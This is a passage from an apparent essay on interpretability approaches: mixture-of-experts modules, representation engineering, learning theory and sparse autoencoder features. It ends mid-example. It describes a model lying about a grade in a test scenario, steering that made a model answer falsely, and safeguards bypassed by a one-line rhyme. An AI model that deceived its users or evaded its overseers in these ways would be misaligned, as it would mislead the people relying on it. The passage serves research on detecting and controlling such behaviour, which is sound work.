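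Herbst and colleagues make the fullest case for treating these experts as units of explanation. They argue that the neurons in a dense feed-forward layer are active on almost every token, so the layer's total output mixes too many computations for a short label to describe. The router sends an expert only some tokens, which tend to be related in meaning or grammar, and the expert's neurons appear to be less polysemantic than those of a dense layer. If most of an expert's neurons each represent one concept, and its inputs are related, its combined output should amount to a task that a person can name, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

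Developers adopted this design because it makes large models cheaper to run. If it also makes them easier to understand, nobody has to persuade companies to accept slower or weaker models for the sake of interpretability, as most other proposals would require. This is the modular position's greatest advantage. Herbst and colleagues expect experts to become easier to interpret as each token uses a smaller share of them, so the trend towards sparser routing would even help.

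The router's record doesn't show what each expert contributed, though. Herbst and colleagues point out that an expert selected for a token may still output a vector close to zero, so researchers have to measure what the expert added to the residual stream.

### What the argument needs

For experts to serve as modules in Simon's sense, four things have to be true:

1. **Separable:** an expert's behaviour depends mainly on its own weights and its input, so researchers can study it alone.
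2. **Describable:** a person can state what the expert does much more briefly than by listing its weights.
3. **Simply combined:** descriptions of the individual experts are enough to work out what several of them do together.
4. **Stable across inputs:** a description that fits the expert on one collection of text also fits it on others.

Experts within one layer compute their outputs independently. For a given input vector, expert 3 produces the same output whether or not expert 7 also runs. But the input vector contains everything that earlier layers have added. If a researcher disables an expert in layer 5, the vectors arriving at layer 6 change, and the router there may choose different experts. The architecture therefore guarantees independence only within a layer, and experts in later layers could still depend strongly on those in earlier ones.

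Simon proposed identifying social groups by who interacts with whom rather than by who lives near whom. Physical things that interact strongly are usually close together, but telephone wires and nerve cells allow strong, specific interactions over long distances. Similarly, an expert's place in the architecture doesn't reliably show which other experts it interacts with, since two experts in distant layers might interact strongly while two in the same layer barely interact.

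Some parts may also interact with nearly all the others. Simon met this problem in economics, where most industries depend mainly on a few others but consumption is strongly linked to most of them, and he had to loosen his definition to allow for it. Shared experts could play a similar role to consumption in a language model. *DeepSeek* (2025) describes them as intended to hold knowledge that many contexts need, which should leave the routed experts free to specialise. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, Qwen3-235B uses 8 of 128 experts per token and has no shared expert, and its developers rely on balancing the load over large batches to let common abilities form among the routed experts. A model without shared experts still needs common knowledge, so some of its routed experts may end up doing general work.

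Measurements so far have given mixed results on whether experts are describable. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) notes that some studies find experts taking part in several domains, while others connect routing with token identity or activation geometry. It examines specialised neurons within and across experts, which would be the better choice if the meaningful groups don't match the experts that engineers defined.

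Reasoning about modules also still depends on microscopic work, because Olah's point that we must know what the variables mean applies to the vectors that an expert receives and returns. Researchers can avoid this work by labeling each expert according to the text on which it is most active, but a label such as "closes brackets in LaTeX" leaves out anything else the expert adds to the residual stream.

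The last condition matters most for safety. A reader of *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* commented that a broad model of a network holds only within some domain of validity. In Simon's building, for example, a single thermometer per room is misleading just after somebody lights a heater in one cubicle. Similarly, if researchers label an expert using ordinary web text, the label might be wrong for a prompt that an attacker has designed to be unusual. Researchers need some way to tell when a coarse description has stopped applying, and the router's record may not provide one because it shows only which experts ran.

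### Four billion combinations

Even if every expert had a clear and stable description, researchers would still have to explain what experts do in combination. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), which introduced a design that many later models use, compares two layers that need about the same amount of computation per token. The first chooses 2 of 16 experts, which allows 120 different sets. The second splits each expert into four smaller ones and chooses 8 of 64, which allows 4,426,165,368 sets.

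| Experts used | Possible sets in one layer |
|---|---|
| 2 of 16 | 120 |
| 8 of 64 | about 4.4 billion |
| 8 of 128 | about 1.4 trillion |
| 16 of 896 | about 7 × 10³³ |

The last two rows correspond to Qwen3-235B and Kimi K3. Two layers that each choose 8 of 64 experts already allow about 2 × 10¹⁹ sequences of choices. DeepSeekMoE seeks this flexibility because it should let the model acquire knowledge more precisely, and it also expects smaller experts to specialise more. This helps interpretability in one way and hinders it in another, since a narrower expert should be easier to describe but does less of the computation alone.

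A large number of combinations doesn't by itself make a model impossible to understand through its experts. English has far more possible sentences than anyone could list, but people understand new ones because they know the words and the rules for combining them. Simon made a similar point about proteins, whose variety comes from arrangements of only twenty amino acids. A layer combines its experts' outputs in a simple weighted sum, so for a given input vector, accurate accounts of the 64 experts would cover all 4.4 billion sets.

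The difficulty arises when later layers use the sum. Suppose experts A and B each add 1 to the same direction in the residual stream, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts 1.5 from the total and applies a ReLU. The neuron's activation is zero with either expert alone and 0.5 with both. A researcher who tests the experts one at a time will conclude that neither affects this neuron. To find the effect, they would have to test the pair, and 64 experts form 2,016 pairs, not counting groups of three or more. Similarly, a list of a protein's amino acids doesn't by itself reveal how the chain will fold.

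How serious this is depends on how many combinations models actually use and how often experts' effects interact. If a router mostly picks from a few hundred recurring groups of experts, researchers could study each group as a unit. But they will be able to predict little from labels for single experts if the router uses billions of combinations and later layers respond to the differences among them.

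A complete catalogue of a model's experts would also leave out attention. In the standard design that *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes, experts replace feed-forward layers, so no router divides up the attention layers, and all their heads run on every token. Attention also carries experts' outputs between positions in the text, so what an expert computes at one word can affect the processing of a much later one. The catalogue would therefore miss induction heads, which do their copying entirely within attention layers.

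Attention heads also give us reason not to expect too much from boundaries alone. Like experts, heads work in parallel and have their own weights, so the argument from separate construction applies to them too. Researchers have identified what some heads do, but the 2022 circuit showed that many heads can share a single simple task. Anyone who argues for studying experts has to explain why they should be easier to understand than heads. The best available answer is that the router sends each expert only some of the tokens, whereas every head receives all of them.

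### How much would understanding cost?

Two AI alignment researchers debated whether modularity would make it feasible to understand neural networks. In *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* (2020), Daniel Filan proposed that developers should be able to inspect a system before deploying it and determine whether it could cause human extinction and might try to. He wanted the inspection to rely on a mechanistic understanding of the network, and hoped that developers could train networks to be easier to inspect with little or no loss of performance. He also listed objections to his proposal, including that there might be no practical way to extract the necessary information from a typical network.

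Rohin Shah replied in the comments that analysing networks was useful, but that he didn't expect it to work as a filter on dangerous systems. He thought the difficulty would grow linearly with the size of the system in the best case, where networks are "nice and modular". He thought faster growth was more likely, because modules that people can understand might be hard to find even where they exist. Filan said this seemed basically right and was why he was researching how to make networks modular and identify their modules.

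Shah argued that it wasn't enough for the cost of understanding a network to grow linearly with its size. If understanding a network costs 100 times as much as training it, and both costs grow at the same rate, understanding a larger network will still cost 100 times as much as training it, which no developer would pay. Filan answered that training costs should grow faster than linearly. Using published scaling laws, he roughly estimated that they rise as the number of parameters to the power 1.6. On that estimate, a network with ten times the parameters costs about 40 times as much to train. If the cost of understanding it rises only tenfold, the ratio falls from 100 to about 25. Shah accepted that this was plausible but doubted that it would work out so well in practice.

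Shah admitted that he had made up the figure of 100, and that an estimate based on existing work would be much higher. Olah's group had spent perhaps ten person-years on one image classifier. At $250,000 per person-year, that is $2.5 million spent on a network that cost about $50 to train, a ratio of 50,000. He thought counting the cost of collecting data might reduce the ratio by a factor of ten, and he allowed smaller reductions for researchers' time and repeated training runs.

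The absolute cost is a problem even if Filan is right about the ratio. The classifier, InceptionV1, has roughly 7 million parameters, so $2.5 million comes to about 36 cents per parameter. At that price, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would cost about a trillion dollars. This is not a forecast, because the early work included learning how to do the analysis, and automation can lower the price a great deal. For example, Herbst and colleagues used one language model to propose labels for hundreds of experts and another to score them. Still, a cost that grows only linearly can be unaffordable if the starting price is high. To save money by studying modules, researchers need descriptions whose cost depends on the number of modules and not on everything inside them.

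Shah's other objection was that all abstractions leak. Every simplified account of a module omits something, and when researchers build one account on another, the omissions can hide a real problem. Programmers understand the code they write and still produce bugs. Filan suggested retraining each module separately to match the researchers' account of it. He hoped the remaining errors would then be unrelated to each other and would make the system perform worse without causing a catastrophe. Shah guessed that abstractions leak because no good leak-free ones exist, in which case the retraining wouldn't work very well.

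They also disagreed about how much detail counts as understanding. Shah doubted that anyone understands how a laptop loads a website down to the individual gates, the tiny switches in its chips. Filan replied that nobody needs to, because an engineer with a nearly complete understanding of the intermediate systems can represent the gates by a uniform rate of random errors. This applies Simon's second licence, that the details below matter only in aggregate, to a computer. It works for laptops because engineers designed the gates so that any errors would be random and unrelated. The neurons inside an expert were not designed that way, and a hidden tendency to deceive would not be random.

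### Building from modules that people already understand

Another commenter thought that Shah had drawn the wrong lesson from laptops. Engineers developed laptops over many years, understanding the components as they went, and AI developers might do the same. They could train a few small modules that each do one thing, learn how each one works, use them to build larger modules, and repeat until they have a powerful system.

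Shah agreed that building up from small modules could produce the kind of understanding that laptop companies have. As he had read Filan's plan, developers would instead train a whole network at once, with some pressure towards modularity, and then try to understand the result, which is much more like studying a laptop that fell out of the sky. But he objected that training everything together is far more competitive, so a company that developed its modules one at a time would probably fall behind.

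Mixture-of-experts models are partly designed and partly learned. Engineers set the boundaries between experts before training starts, which makes the modules easier to find. But all the experts learn at the same time, and nobody checks what one has learned before another begins to depend on it.

Shah suggested a compromise in which developers train a moderately capable system all at once, work out what its modules do, and reuse them when training a more capable one. Researchers would then have fewer new parts to explain each time. This works only if the reused modules keep doing the same thing in the new system. If developers keep training them with the rest of the system, the old explanations may stop being true. Freezing the modules makes the explanations more likely to stay true, but training can then no longer improve them, and even a frozen module can behave unexpectedly when the new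 parts send it inputs it has never received.

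## The case for starting from regularities of the whole network

Researchers who explain a network part by part, whether the parts are features or experts, have to worry that a part will behave differently when something around it changes. Others start with patterns of the whole network, such as a direction in its activations that tracks honesty or a law that relates the best training settings to the network's size. Dan Hendrycks has made the most forceful case for this top-down approach.

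### Complex systems and short explanations

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) begins with how scientists study complex systems, which have huge numbers of components joined by countless weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons. If a neural network has countless weak connections and no strongly bound parts, Herbert Simon's method of studying parts separately can't be applied to it.

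They also argue that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind must leave things out. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while such an explanation runs to about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which makes it at least a billion times smaller. If it lost nothing, developers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. The explanation will probably omit the unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, which are often the cases that matter for safety.

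Potts often hears a general form of this argument, that faithful explanations grow with the system until they are too long to be useful. It is a good argument against anyone who promises to explain a model in a paragraph, but Olah's proposal is closer to the documentation of a large program, which can be very long because nobody needs to read it all at once. The argument also counts against Hendrycks's own alternative, since a coarse description omits even more of the rare cases. His best reply is that he wants to measure and adjust particular traits, which doesn't require a complete explanation.

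Hendrycks and Hiscott then review the record of interpretability research and judge the returns to be "roughly nonexistent". Besides disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, they cite these cases:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier. A 2020 paper found that some of these maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values.
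- In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron of the language model BERT. On a different dataset the pattern vanished, and other kinds of sentence activated the neuron most.
- In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that handle one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

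The saliency maps provide little evidence about the microscopic programme, because they were never an attempt to recover a network's algorithm. The BERT and Chinchilla results are stronger evidence against it. In both cases, an explanation of some small parts held on the inputs researchers had used to form it but held less well on others, so it did not reliably predict what those parts would do. Hendrycks's alternative also has to make predictions that hold on new inputs.

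### Finding a direction for honesty

That alternative is representation engineering, which Zou, Phan, Hendrycks and colleagues presented in *Representation Engineering* (2023) as a top-down approach to transparency. They borrow a contrast from neuroscience, where one tradition explains thinking by the connections between neurons and another by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Representation engineering follows the second tradition, in that researchers study patterns of activations directly and leave aside the circuits that produce them.

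A survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), divides the work into reading a representation and using it for control. To find a direction for honesty, Zou and colleagues took true statements and instructed a chat model to be honest in some runs and dishonest in others. They recorded the activations at each token of the response, subtracted the dishonest runs' activations from the honest runs', and used a standard statistical method to find the main direction of the differences. Typically, 5 to 128 examples are enough.

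Suppose a layer had only two numbers. For a statement about Everest, the activations are (3, 1) when the model is honest and (1, 1.2) when it is dishonest. For a statement about Paris, they are (4, 5) and (2, 4.8). The differences are (2, −0.2) and (2, 0.2), so the honesty direction is $v = (1, 0)$. The second number varies a lot with the topic, but the subtraction almost removes it. To score a new activation such as (1.5, 3), we multiply it by $v$ entry by entry and add the results, which gives 1.5. The honest examples have an average score of 3.5 and the dishonest ones 1.5, so the new activation looks dishonest.

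The real direction classified over 90% of held-out examples correctly. Zou and colleagues turned it into a lie detector by summing scores from the 20 middle layers at each token, and tried it on stories in which the model had a reason to lie but had not been told to lie. In one, a student who has thrown away the teacher's gradebook must report a grade. The detector responded when the model claimed a B+ instead of a D−, and also when the model remarked that a higher grade would raise suspicion, which was a thought about lying and not a lie. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that it may not reliably track intent.

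For control, researchers add the direction to the activations $R$ while the model runs, or subtract it, or remove whatever part of $R$ lies along it:

$$R' = R \pm \alpha v \qquad \text{or} \qquad R' = R - \frac{R^\top v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. In the example, removal turns (1.5, 3) into (0, 3). When Zou and colleagues subtracted the honesty direction, a model that had correctly named Everest as the highest mountain instead placed the highest mountain in the United States.

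They also tested control on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 35.9% correctly. Adding a fixed direction to its activations raised this to 42.4%. Computing a new direction for each input raised it to 54.0%, but took more than three times as much computation. The gap suggests that one fixed direction captures only some of what the model does differently when it answers truthfully.

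A direction can also classify inputs accurately without being useful for controlling the model. Zou and colleagues compared several methods of finding a direction for utility, meaning how desirable a situation is. The direction that classified situations most accurately had little or no effect on the model's output when they added or subtracted it. They therefore recommend testing whether adding a direction changes behaviour, whether removing it harms performance, and whether restoring it repairs the harm.

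Later work has found control unreliable. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. A steering vector, the direction researchers add to control the model, often works on average but has no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others. Braun found steering more reliable when the differences in the training examples pointed the same way, as they nearly do in the example above, and when the two kinds of example separated cleanly along the direction. Braun's explanation is that a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents some behaviours. Different kinds of training prompt also gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so it is hard to call any of them the model's own representation of the behaviour.

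*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested newer models, using vectors meant to make them acknowledge cues in the prompt that might sway their answers. The effect depended mainly on which dataset the researchers applied a vector to, and much less on which dataset they had derived it from. For Qwen-3.5 9B, steering worked consistently on only one dataset, but vectors derived from any of the datasets worked there, even those that had no effect on the data they came from. These vectors generalised better than the BERT neuron did, but researchers must still test a vector to learn where it will work.

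Some mechanistic researchers have nevertheless come to favour simple methods of this kind. Anthropic's researchers used the same sort of subtraction to find the direction they removed from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations.

### A mechanics of learning

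Representation engineering studies trained networks, whereas *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls for a theory of how networks come to be as they are. Jamie Simon, a theorist with a doctorate in physics, and his colleagues call this theory learning mechanics. It would describe training mathematically, in quantities averaged over many weights or inputs, and would aim to predict what typically happens more than the worst cases.

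Simon and colleagues are optimistic because engineers know the architecture, the data, the objective and the rule that updates the weights, and can record every weight at every step. The obstacle is complexity, and they think a theory that tracks individual parameters in a practical system is "all but hopeless". But they also think averages can be simple even when the details are not. In an interview with Imbue, a company that funds his research, Jamie Simon pointed out that a box of 100 gas particles is harder to describe than a lungful of air, because the laws of gases become more accurate as particles are added. Large networks may likewise be easier for this kind of theory to describe than small ones.

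Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

- **Solvable cases.** If theorists remove the nonlinear functions from a deep network, they can often solve its training exactly. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in its data before the weaker ones, and ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler things first.
- **Limits.** When the number of neurons in each layer goes to infinity, theorists can describe the whole population without following any single neuron. Depending on how they scale the weights, the network either keeps nearly the same internal features throughout training (the "lazy" case) or develops new ones (the "rich" case).
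- **Simple laws.** Scaling laws are the best-known example. Theorists can't yet predict their exponents from the data and architecture, though they have proposed several explanations, including one based on superposition.
- **Hyperparameters.** These are the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Theorists have worked out how some of them should change together.
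- **Universality.** Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. The internal representations of language and vision models also seem to grow more alike as the models improve, although this depends on how researchers measure similarity.

Another simple law concerns how sharply the error curves as the weights change. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature $\lambda$, an update with learning rate $\eta$ moves a weight from distance $x$ to distance $(1 - \eta\lambda)x$. If $\eta = 0.1$ and the curvature is 19, the factor is −0.9, so the weight overshoots but ends up closer to the bottom. If the curvature is 21, the factor is −1.1, and each step takes the weight farther away. The threshold is $2/\eta$, which is 20 here. When researchers train real networks on the full dataset at every step, the largest curvature typically rises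 to about $2/\eta$ and then stays near it. They can therefore predict the largest curvature of a network with a vast number of weights from the learning rate alone.

Simon and colleagues also list seven qualities that a mature theory should have. It should be fundamental, deriving its results from the training process, and mathematical, making exact statements. It should be predictive, so that simple experiments can check it, and comprehensive, covering training, internal representations and final weights together. It should be intuitive, and useful for tuning networks, designing datasets and supporting safety work. Finally, it should be humble about its limits. They expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, so it may well not apply to ARC's miniature models.

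### Tuning a large model by tuning a small one

The programme's best practical result concerns the learning rate. Developers can't afford to train a huge model many times to find the right value, and a value that works for a small model often fails for a large one. A rough calculation shows why the right value can change with model size.

A neuron in a network of width $n$ computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, each of size about 1. The weights start out random, with typical size $1/\sqrt{n}$, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum is about 1 at any width. One step of Adam, a common training method, then changes each weight by about the learning rate $\eta$. These changes line up with the inputs, so their effects add up and shift the sum by about $\eta n$.

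With $\eta = 0.001$, the shift is about 0.26 at a width of 256 but about 8.2 at a width of 8,192, which would swamp the original signal. To keep the shift the same in a network 32 times as wide, an engineer should divide the learning rate by 32. More generally, theorists write

$$\eta = \eta_0 \, n^{c}$$

where $\eta_0$ is the part that stays fixed across widths and $c$ is −1 in this case.

Greg Yang and colleagues worked out such exponents systematically in a scheme called the Maximal Update Parameterization, or µP, which keeps the change in features per training step similar across networks of different widths. In an experiment with transformers of several widths, the best learning rate fell as width grew under the usual scheme but stayed nearly constant under µP. Engineers can therefore tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a wider one. In the Imbue interview, Jamie Simon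 compared this to testing a small model of a bridge, which is informative only if we know how the strength of materials changes with size.

People disagree about how much the theory contributed. Jamie Simon says that developers used the technique a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Quick Paper Review*, a critical response to the paper, treats such scaling rules as the field's main practical success, but says engineers could also find them by experiment or from a toy model. It adds that engineers working on language models say academic theory of this kind has not been useful to them. Neither side gives figures. Simon and colleagues concede that their mathematics, which assumes extremely wide networks, doesn't fully explain why the transfer works so well at ordinary widths.

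µP does meet one demand of predictive understanding, because it gives a good setting for a network that nobody has trained yet. But it gives no information about what that network will say.

### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues accept this division of labour. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They say interpretability is mostly qualitative because meaningful concepts are hard to describe mathematically. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it. Learning mechanics is quantitative, so the same difficulty prevents it from explaining a model's concepts by itself.

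They think theorists could help interpretability researchers by examining four assumptions that those researchers often make without proof: that features are directions, that features and circuits are in identifiable places, that each matters for only a few inputs, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. If theorists could derive these assumptions from the way networks train, researchers would know when to rely on them. Theorists could also explain why a mechanism forms, much as evolution explains why animals have the organs they do.

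In return, interpretability gives theorists specific things to explain, such as induction heads. It also draws their attention to the structure of real data, which they have often replaced with something much simpler. This exchange has already worked for modular arithmetic (addition on a clock face). Interpretability researchers found that networks trained on it represent numbers with wave-like features, and Kunin told Imbue that he and Jamie Simon had since proved, within their own framework, why training produces these features.

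*Interpretability through two lenses* makes a similar case for approaching interpretability as physics, and criticizes the biological approach more sharply. Researchers who look for features attach extra networks to a model and end up with millions of new objects to interpret, which can add to the complexity they hoped to reduce. The hope is to find something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models.

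### Average laws and single failures

A commenter on that essay objected that a user can sometimes get past a model's safeguards with a one-sentence rhyme. A variable that averages over millions of parameters doesn't reveal such an event. Suppose a hidden flaw affects one prediction in ten million and raises the error on it by 5. The average error rises by 0.0000005, too little to notice on a scaling curve. Two models could appear at the same point on the curve even if only one has the flaw.

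The essay's author replied that the second law was meant to illustrate a general guiding principle, like the impossibility of perpetual motion, and that features and circuits remain useful. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection for anyone who has to decide whether a particular model is safe. *Quick Paper Review* similarly argues that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms inside a given network and so can't be used to audit one.

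A commenter on the review gave a better defence. In statistical physics, some properties depend on the details of a system and others do not. Almost any large collection of particles can behave like a gas, whereas the strength of a piece of metal can depend on flaws in that particular piece. A theory of learning could sort the properties of networks in a similar way, perhaps with the help of renormalisation, a method for working out which details stop mattering at larger scales. Engineers could use such a theory to identify which properties they must inspect model by model, though it wouldn't find the flaws in a particular model. The reviewer was not persuaded and replied that toy models of superposition, which use much simpler mathematics, have been more productive than all of deep learning theory.

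Simon and colleagues have one line of work that does reach individual cases. In the lazy limit, a training step on example $x'$ changes the output for input $x$ in proportion to

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

where $f$ is the network's output, $\theta$ stands for its weights and $\nabla_\theta$ measures how the output responds to small changes in them. Researchers use this quantity to estimate which training examples pushed a model towards a particular answer. The formula assumes that the network's features barely change during training, which is a poor description of training from scratch. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that it fits the later fine-tuning of language models better, so it may help to explain behaviour that developers add at that stage.

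Simon and colleagues also respond to the complaint that decades of theory have produced little. They reply that large networks are recent and that their regularities are only now visible. They agree that a full theory of language models is a long way off, but expect partial theories to be useful before then. Others say that researchers need a theory of data, and Simon and colleagues think they need both that and a theory of networks. Some also doubt the work is needed because AI systems will understand themselves before people understand them. The reply most likely to hold up is that people who oversee those systems will still need a theory they can read.

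### Where the positions conflict

Hendrycks's position is the real rival to a microscopic paradigm. He wants the field to put fewer resources into circuits, and thinks developers can make models safer by working directly on representations. Zou and colleagues go further and doubt that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle, because many networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers. They take this as evidence that successive layers gradually refine a shared representation. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a system can survive the loss of a part that has a definite job, as an aircraft can fly with one engine out. The finding does add to the problem of self-repair.

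Learning mechanics conflicts much less with the microscopic programme, because Olah's basic units are features, not the individual parameters that Simon and colleagues consider hopeless to track. One of the ten open problems Simon and colleagues list is how to define a feature formally, and a microscopic paradigm needs an answer to that more than learning mechanics does. But if training turns out not to produce features with the properties that interpretability researchers assume, the microscopic programme will have to find another unit.

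Representation engineering could also complement the study of a network's smallest parts, whatever Hendrycks recommends about funding. An honesty direction and one of Olah's features are both directions in a network's activations, so a researcher can find such a direction by subtraction and then trace which parts of the network write to it and read from it. This would be most useful where steering is unreliable. Braun's measurements help predict which behaviours will be hard to steer, but explaining why a vector backfires on a particular prompt probably requires finding out what the network does with it.

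## Has the microscopic approach found its basic unit?

Researchers who take the microscopic approach have already changed their basic unit once, from the neuron to the feature, and some now want to replace the feature with a component of the weights. These changes could be ordinary scientific progress or a sign that the field never had settled foundations.

### Does the field have a paradigm?

In 2024, one interpretability researcher argued that the field lacked good paradigms, meaning ones that have strong evidence, apply to many different cases and give later researchers something to build on. The mathematical account of transformers by Elhage and colleagues did well on all three criteria, but it describes a network in terms of large matrices, which is a bit like answering a biological question with chemistry. The idea that features are directions did much worse. Nobody could define a feature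 without referring to the network's representations. Researchers who failed to find a direction for a concept couldn't tell whether their data were bad, the network stored the concept in another way, or the concept was never one of its features. Superposition explained polysemantic neurons, but so did other hypotheses, such as that a network has no more features than neurons but stores them along directions that don't line up with the neurons.

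In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Lee Sharkey, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field has always had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the tradition of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. Neuroscientists already believed that networks represent things, that many neurons can share a representation, and that abstract representations build on simpler ones. Researchers who search for the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron are doing what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with living neurons in 1959, and disabling part of a network resembles cooling or burning part of a brain.

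Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two "waves", which are smaller paradigms with their own concepts and standards. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers mostly studied neurons, and just showing that a network contained understandable structure was a real contribution. Polysemantic neurons brought that wave to a crisis. The second wave began in 2022 with the work on superposition, and sparse autoencoders became its main tool. Sharkey thinks it entered its own crisis in 2025. He also thinks the first crisis was partly avoidable, because neuroscientists had known about neurons with mixed responses since about 1998.

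He doesn't consider the inheritance good news, since neuroscience has made slow progress. Adam Shai, replying to the post, was more pessimistic and thought neuroscientists lacked the right framework as well as good access to brains. Researchers have had artificial networks for years and can run almost any experiment on them, but they still haven't got very far with the inherited ideas. A well-known exercise in neuroscience supports his view. Standard methods such as disabling one part at a time fail to reveal how a microprocessor works, even though engineers understand microprocessors completely.

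Shai also doubted that decomposing the weights, which Sharkey had tentatively suggested as the start of a third wave, was very different from decomposing activations. To make the point, he replaced "parameter" with "activation" in part of Sharkey's argument. Sharkey answered that he had not called weight decomposition a new paradigm, or even a new wave. He said it keeps most second-wave ideas but is meant to resolve that wave's anomalies.

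Much of this dispute is about words. Sharkey accepts that the field may lack a paradigm if we view it as a branch of machine learning, and he isn't sure that the question affects what anyone should work on. Another commenter asked what he would call a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm, if not "pre-paradigmatic". But the sceptic of 2024 and Sharkey agree that the field has no satisfactory definition of a feature, which is a serious problem for a microscopic theory whether or not the field has a paradigm.

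### Neurons

Neurons have regained some support as the basic unit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a recent Goodfire essay arguing that many individual neurons in feed-forward layers are already interpretable. In the essay's example, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B answers a two-step riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. When Goodfire's researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24, compared with 0.91 when they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

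Yavuz tested what this sort of evidence can establish, using groups of 12 neurons in smaller models. In one experiment, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons had similar effects on rephrased and new questions. The model depended on a steady signal from these neurons, but Yavuz found no sign that the signal carried anything about a particular city. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, and replacing their activations with those from other capital questions barely changed the answers. Without the replacement test, a researcher might have concluded that the neurons store knowledge about capitals.

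A group of neurons can pass the usual tests without having the meaning researchers would give it. Comparing the group with random neurons isn't enough to rule this out, and Yavuz's extra check takes little work.

### Sparse autoencoder features

What a sparse autoencoder finds depends on how many dictionary entries researchers allow and on the pressure to use few entries at once.

If the dictionary is too small, some features will be missing. Suppose a model represents Welsh text differently from other text. Training will assign a small dictionary's entries to more common features, and there may be no entry for Welsh. A researcher who searched the dictionary would then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't distinguish Welsh.

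A larger dictionary can cause feature splitting, in which several narrow entries replace a broad one. An entry for closing brackets might split into separate entries for LaTeX, Python and ordinary prose. Each fits its own inputs more closely, and still only one is active at a time. But the network may have a single mechanism for closing brackets, and the dictionary would make it look like three.

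Feature absorption leaves unexpected gaps in when an entry is active. Suppose one entry represents words that begin with S. The word "short" should activate two entries, one for the initial S and one for the word itself. But if training builds the S direction into the entry for "short", that entry alone reproduces the activations just as well. The S entry then stays inactive on "short", though it is active on most other S words. Someone who relied on its label would make wrong predictions about the exceptions.

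Splitting and absorption both improve the score the autoencoder is trained on, so training it better won't remove them. Sharkey takes them as a sign that sparsity is the wrong thing to optimise. Larger dictionaries don't seem to converge on indivisible features either. If the data contain red squares, blue squares and red circles, a dictionary that separates colour from shape needs two entries to describe each object, but a dictionary with an entry for each combination needs only one. Optimising for sparsity therefore favours the combinations, even if the network itself handles colour and shape separately.

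Sharkey lists other anomalies. Some features seem to need several dimensions, and researchers have no general way to tell where one of these ends and another begins. The theory doesn't explain why features are arranged geometrically as they are. Researchers have proposed ways to handle features that extend across layers or attention heads, but the proposals don't fit together.

He thinks the last straw was a 2025 Google DeepMind study that tested sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training examples. Linear probes on the activations themselves did better than classifiers that used the autoencoders' features. This doesn't prove that the features are unreal, since a real part of a network needn't make the best detector. But usefulness was one of the main reasons to accept features that nobody could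 define, and Sharkey describes the evidence for it as mixed.

### Components of the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves into a sum of components. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network with a different design, so it can compute things that the original can't. Every component, by contrast, is a piece of the original network's weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a team that includes Sharkey, want the components to meet four requirements:

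- They add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Researchers can switch off the unneeded ones, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each one is as simple as possible.

A small example shows what these requirements do. Suppose a layer has two inputs, one for French and one for code, and multiplies them by a two-by-two matrix of weights. We can write the matrix as a sum of two components:

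$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

One component detects French and outputs (2, 1), and the other detects code and outputs (1, 3). On French text the input is (1, 0), so the code component contributes nothing and we can remove it.

Many other pairs also add up to this matrix, for example

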